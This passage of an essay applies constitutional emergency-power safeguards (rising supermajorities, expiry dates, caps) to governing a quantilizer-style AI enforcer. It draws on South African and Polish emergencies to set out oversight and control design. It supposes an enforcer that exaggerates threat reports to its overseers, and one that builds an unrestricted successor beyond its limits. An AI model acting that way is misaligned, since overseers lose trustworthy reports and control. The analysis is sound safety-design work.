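Minow's other objection, that Congress could repeal the voting rule by a simple majority, is harder to answer. Ackerman proposed putting much of his design into an ordinary law because he thought a constitutional amendment had no chance. The 59% of the House who wanted to renew the Patriot Act could therefore have repealed the voting rule first. An enforcer's voting rule would have the same weakness if the operators could edit it themselves.

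A board for an enforcer would also need enough members for each threshold to require a different number of votes. With nine members, Ackerman's thresholds of a majority, 60%, 70% and 80% require five, six, seven and eight votes. With six members, the first two both require four votes and the last two both require five.

Suppose eight of the nine members support a looser q straight after a breach, and then one of them changes sides every two months, before the next vote. The third vote fails because it needs seven members in favor and gets six, so the loosening lasts four months. If every vote needed only a simple majority, it would last eight months. But if eight members never change their minds, the loosening can continue indefinitely under either rule. The board's independence therefore matters more than the exact percentages, and the director who wants the change should not appoint its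 members.

The best time to set up such a board is before the first breach. *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) describes how House Republicans insisted on the Patriot Act's expiry clauses despite strong objections from the president's negotiators. They could insist because the president needed their votes. Operators who can change q on their own don't need anyone else's approval, so nobody can demand an expiry date.

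### South Africa's rule, and the law it used for COVID-19

The *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* contains the first rising majority in any constitution, according to Ackerman. Section 37 allows a state of emergency only when something threatens the life of the nation and a declaration is necessary to restore peace and order. The emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The Assembly can extend it for up to three months at a time, after a public debate. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's 400 members (201 votes), and every later one needs at least 60% (240 votes). Courts can also strike down the declaration or any extension.

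Ackerman worried that one party might reach 60% alone. When he wrote, the African National Congress (ANC) had won 266 seats at the last election, so it could have renewed an emergency for as long as it liked.

South Africa used the Disaster Management Act of 2002, rather than section 37, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A minister declared a national state of disaster under the act on March 15, 2020, and the resulting regulations confined people to their homes, closed schools, restricted alcohol sales and banned the sale of hot cooked food. A state of disaster lapses after three months, but the minister can extend it a month at a time by publishing a notice. According to Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, Parliament has no role in declaring, extending or ending one.

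The state of disaster lasted 750 days. The last notice, the South African Government's *Extension of a National State of Disaster (COVID-19)* (2022), extended it to April 15, 2022, so it had been renewed a month at a time for 22 months. Ackerman considered the rule in section 37 too simple, but it would have been a real constraint. An emergency of the same length would have needed eight votes in the Assembly, seven of them with a 60% majority. The ANC then held 230 seats, so it would have had to persuade at least ten members of other parties in each of those seven.

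The Democratic Alliance, then the main opposition party, argued that the Act allowed an emergency in all but name. The Constitutional Court of South Africa rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (February 2026). The majority held that a state of emergency lets the government set aside some constitutional rights, whereas disaster regulations must still pass the ordinary test for limiting them. *Case CCT 150/24* (2026), the court's summary for journalists, notes that courts struck down some COVID-19 rules for failing that test. The three dissenting judges thought that regulations under either law could restrict people's rights to a similar degree, and would have let the Assembly cancel them.

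The government may well have had good reasons for its choice. An epidemic doesn't obviously threaten peace and order, and a milder law that left the courts in charge was a natural place to start. In *Statement by President Cyril Ramaphosa on the termination of the National State*, Ramaphosa also ended the state of disaster 11 days before the last extension ran out, explaining that daily deaths had fallen from 420 at their peak in July 2021 to 12. He kept a few rules, such as indoor masks, for another 30 days.

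Even so, the constitution's strictest safeguard had no effect on two years of severe restrictions, because the government could get similar powers under a law with weaker safeguards. An enforcer's operators could get around a strict rule in the same way. If lowering q takes seven votes out of nine but a duty officer can add new actions to the base distribution, operators will be tempted to add actions after a breach. The voting rule should therefore cover every change that raises the bound on serious harm, whatever the operators call it.

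### Six breaches under different rules

The enforcer in the earlier model starts at q = 0.1, where the chance of serious harm is at most 0.01 per decision. Suppose breaches occur in months 6, 20, 45, 60, 85 and 110, and the operators halve q after each one unless a rule prevents it. The table compares several rules over these ten years. It also gives the highest bound on the chance of serious harm per decision that each rule would allow if all six breaches fell within one year. The last column gives an upper bound on the expected number of serious harms over the ten years when the breaches are spread out, at 100 decisions a year.

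| Rule | Highest bound, breaches spread out | Highest bound, six breaches in one year | Serious harms, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 0.64 | 0.64 | 175 |
| Each loosening lapses after 12 months, but operators always renew it | 0.64 | 0.64 | 175 |
| First loosening is permanent, later ones lapse after 12 months | 0.04 | 0.64 | 29 |
| Each loosening lapses after 12 months | 0.02 | 0.64 | 16 |
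| No more than two halvings, with no lapse | 0.04 | 0.04 | 36 |
| Both a 12-month lapse and a cap of two halvings | 0.02 | 0.04 | 16 |

If the operators never loosened the limit, the last figure would be 10. An expiry date achieves nothing if operators always renew the loosening, as happens with most American national emergencies. The third rule copies the British detention limit, where the first increase had no expiry date. Making the first loosening permanent almost doubles the total harm compared with letting every loosening lapse.

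The 12-month lapse does well on this history because the shortest gap between breaches is 14 months, so each loosening ends before the next begins. It fails when breaches come close together, because the operators can halve q six times before the first loosening lapses. The bound would fall back to 0.01 over the following year, but operators are also under the most pressure to renew during a year of repeated breaches.

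A cap solves this problem because it doesn't depend on timing. With at most two halvings, q can't go below 0.025 and the bound can't exceed 0.04. Without a lapse, though, the enforcer in the ten-year history would reach the cap in month 20 and stay there for the remaining 100 months. The combined rule ties with other rules for the lowest figure in every column.

The rule also has to cover breaches that occur while q is already at the cap. If each new breach restarts the 12-month clock, one breach a year would keep q at 0.025 permanently. If the clock doesn't restart, q starts to recover on schedule, and the operators can halve it again only after another breach.

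Even with perfect scoring, the cap would let the best-hidden shipment in the earlier example through 60% of the time at q = 0.025. Designers who adopt a cap accept that some shipments will get through in a bad year, and they should say so beforehand.

### Keeping the base distribution fixed

All these figures hold only if the base distribution stays the same. Replacing it once with the enforcer's own recent behavior would have the same effect as about 3.3 halvings, which would immediately exceed the cap.

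To prevent this, the designers could keep a frozen copy of the original base distribution and measure every later version of the enforcer against it. Any replacement would then count as a loosening, with its size given by that measurement. It would need the same votes, lapse on the same schedule and use up part of the same cap.

Operators would sometimes have good reasons to update the base distribution. Investigators learn new methods, and a distribution from before smugglers used drones would leave out useful responses to drones. The new data should come from people who work without the enforcer's advice, so that the enforcer's habits don't become the standard it is measured by.

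Even a base built entirely from human behavior could be riskier than the old one. Writing the cap as a maximum bound on harm, such as 0.04, is therefore safer than writing it as a minimum q. If the new methods double the investigators' own rate of serious harm from 0.001 to 0.002, the bound at q = 0.1 doubles to 0.02, and q can then be halved only once, instead of twice, before the bound reaches the cap.

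This version of the cap is harder to check because it requires estimating a very small risk. Operators would need to see investigators make about 3,000 decisions in a row without serious harm to be 95% confident that the base risk is below 0.001. Until they have that evidence, they could treat the new base as a temporary loosening.

### Setting q from the reliability of the proxy

Expiry dates and caps limit how much a breach can change q. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen proposes setting q by the proxy's reliability, so that breaches would no longer change it. Gillen notes that Taylor had proved a similar result earlier.

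The simplest version follows the same reasoning as the bound on hidden harm. If the score differs from the true value by ε on average across the investigators' ordinary actions, then

average error across the enforcer's actions ≤ ε / q.

If the designers can tolerate an average error of E, the lowest safe value of q is ε / E. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.2 give q = 0.1. To justify q = 0.05, the operators would have to show that the error is 0.01 or less, which a missed shipment doesn't do.

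Gillen's own version measures reliability differently, and its best policy isn't always a quantilizer. In some of his examples, the best policy also avoids the very highest-scoring actions because their scores are too uncertain to trust.

The operators can estimate the error from cases they didn't use to build the score. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, the chance that the measured error is too low by more than √(3/(2n)) is at most 5%, where n is the number of cases checked. With 15,000 cases this margin is 0.01, so a measured error of 0.01 supports an upper limit of 0.02. A measured error of 0.005 with a margin of 0.005 could support a limit of 0.01, but that margin takes 60,000 cases. With this method, halving q takes four times as many cases. Sharper formulas need fewer cases when errors are rare.

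A purely theoretical estimate needs no fresh cases, but it can be far too cautious. Gillen cites an estimate that a program for reading handwritten digits had an error rate of at most about 16%, when the actual rate was about 1.8%. Designers who relied on that estimate would set q about nine times too high.

This rule can tighten the limit as well as loosen it. If a yearly check found that the error had risen from 0.02 to 0.04, perhaps because smugglers had learned to fool the score, q would have to go up to 0.2. The operators might resist that after a breach, but they would have to dispute a measurement. They could also combine the two approaches, loosening the limit temporarily and up to a cap in an emergency, and changing it permanently only after a new reliability test. They would then establish whether a change was a temporary response or a recalibration when they made it, rather than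 leaving people to argue about it years later.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* that there is no principled way to choose q. In one world, the true value might collapse as soon as q falls below a certain level. In another, the AI might need a q lower than that to achieve much. The designers don't know which world they are in, so any q they choose could be disastrous. He gives the example of an AI that finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons, where caution is right if the button starts a launch but wrong if it cancels one.

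The inequality is a partial answer to Armstrong, because it limits the average gap between score and true value to ε / q. With a measured error of 0.02 and q = 0.1, the average gap is at most 0.2, which leaves little room for a collapse. But this holds only if the fresh cases resemble the ones the enforcer will face. Gillen concedes that a reliability test is of little use in situations that never appear in the data, and smugglers have a strong incentive to create such situations.

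### Violators who wait

An expiry date gives smugglers the same reason to wait as an announced return to the old limit, but they gain less by waiting if the loosening was small. When q goes back from 0.05 to 0.1, the best-hidden shipment's risk of interception only halves, though that may still be worth a few months' delay. A cap on loosening therefore reduces the gain from waiting as well as limiting harm.

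Suppose the smugglers do wait, and one succeeds every time the limit returns to normal. The operators then halve q for another 12 months. The bound stays close to 0.02 almost permanently, but it goes no higher. That is a poor result for the people who wanted q restored, though much better than a bound of 0.64.

The operators could also make the date the looser limit expires unpredictable. An independent auditor could pick a random month between the sixth and the twelfth, keep it secret, and publish it once the limit was back to normal. Smugglers couldn't plan around the date, and outsiders could still confirm afterwards that the operators had kept to it. But if smugglers could infer q from the enforcer's behavior, they would soon detect the change.

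Smugglers might also want the limit to loosen. A group that wished to discredit the enforcer could send six cheap shipments past it so that the operators' rule raises the bound to 0.64. Any rule that responds automatically to breaches gives violators some control over q, and the cap restricts how far they can raise it.

### Operators who replace the enforcer

Ackerman criticizes absolute time limits on emergencies. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of up to 90 days and a single extension of up to 60. The emergency must then end even if the danger continues, which Ackerman calls "an invitation to lawlessness".

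Poland later got around the deadline legally. In September 2021 it declared a 30-day emergency along its border with Belarus, whose government had been encouraging migrants to cross, and then extended it by 60 days. When the emergency ended in December, the interior minister used an ordinary law that parliament had just amended to keep most outsiders out of the same area.

The operators of a capped enforcer would have similar options. After a third breach in one year, they could buy a second AI system with no limit, or let officers act on a list of targets from an unrestricted model. The enforcer's official bound would stay at 0.04, but nobody would know the real risk. This could easily be worse than allowing a third halving.

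The board might prevent it by allowing a third halving for one month a year if eight of its nine members vote in favor. The bound would reach 0.08 in that month, but an enforcer that spent the rest of the year at the cap would average only about 0.043. Like Ackerman's 80% threshold, this exception gives people a lawful way to act when almost everyone agrees that they must.

The limit should also apply to any system that does the enforcer's work, including systems the enforcer creates. Gillen warns that a quantilizer might build a successor that optimizes without restraint. For example, an investigator might commission a new cargo-screening program, so an enforcer could do so too, without any vote to change q. Gillen suggests penalizing plans that would gain much more power than expected, but calls this only his current best guess.

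### Reports that the enforcer helps to write

A board needs information about breaches, interceptions and threats to decide on each renewal. Much of that information could come from the enforcer itself, which is a problem even if the enforcer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose investigators exaggerate the threat in 2% of their reports, and that exaggerated reports score best because they lead to more interceptions later. The enforcer could then exaggerate in up to 20% of its reports at q = 0.1, 40% at 0.05 and 80% at 0.025. As the limit is loosened, the board can place less trust in the reports it uses to decide whether to restore the limit.

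Ackerman addressed the same difficulty with presidents and prime ministers, who control most of the information about a terrorist threat and have strong reasons to hide their mistakes. He would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing party would choose the one it found least offensive. The committees would see every document immediately and report to the legislature before each vote. After the emergency, an inquiry with an opposition majority would publish its findings within a year.

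Minow thinks this is too optimistic. Journalists and leakers, not congressional oversight, exposed the secret detention and surveillance that followed September 11. She also found little evidence that the opposition party had the independence or courage to challenge the president. Her point also applies to an enforcer's board, since members who fear blame for the next breach may not look hard for reasons to restore the limit.

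The people harmed by an enforcer's mistakes would play the role of an opposition party. Hospitals and chemical companies could choose some of the board's members, who would have direct access to the enforcer's records instead of relying on its summaries. These members would have reasons to exaggerate in the opposite direction from the enforcer, so they shouldn't hold every seat.

The board could also collect its own evidence by sending harmless test packages through customs. It would need roughly 200 packages at each setting for a good chance of telling a 10% interception rate from a 20% one, which a customs service could afford. The tests would show whether a looser q catches more, as long as the enforcer can't recognize them. They wouldn't measure how often the enforcer wrongly cuts off a hospital's supplier, so the board would need a separate count of those harms.
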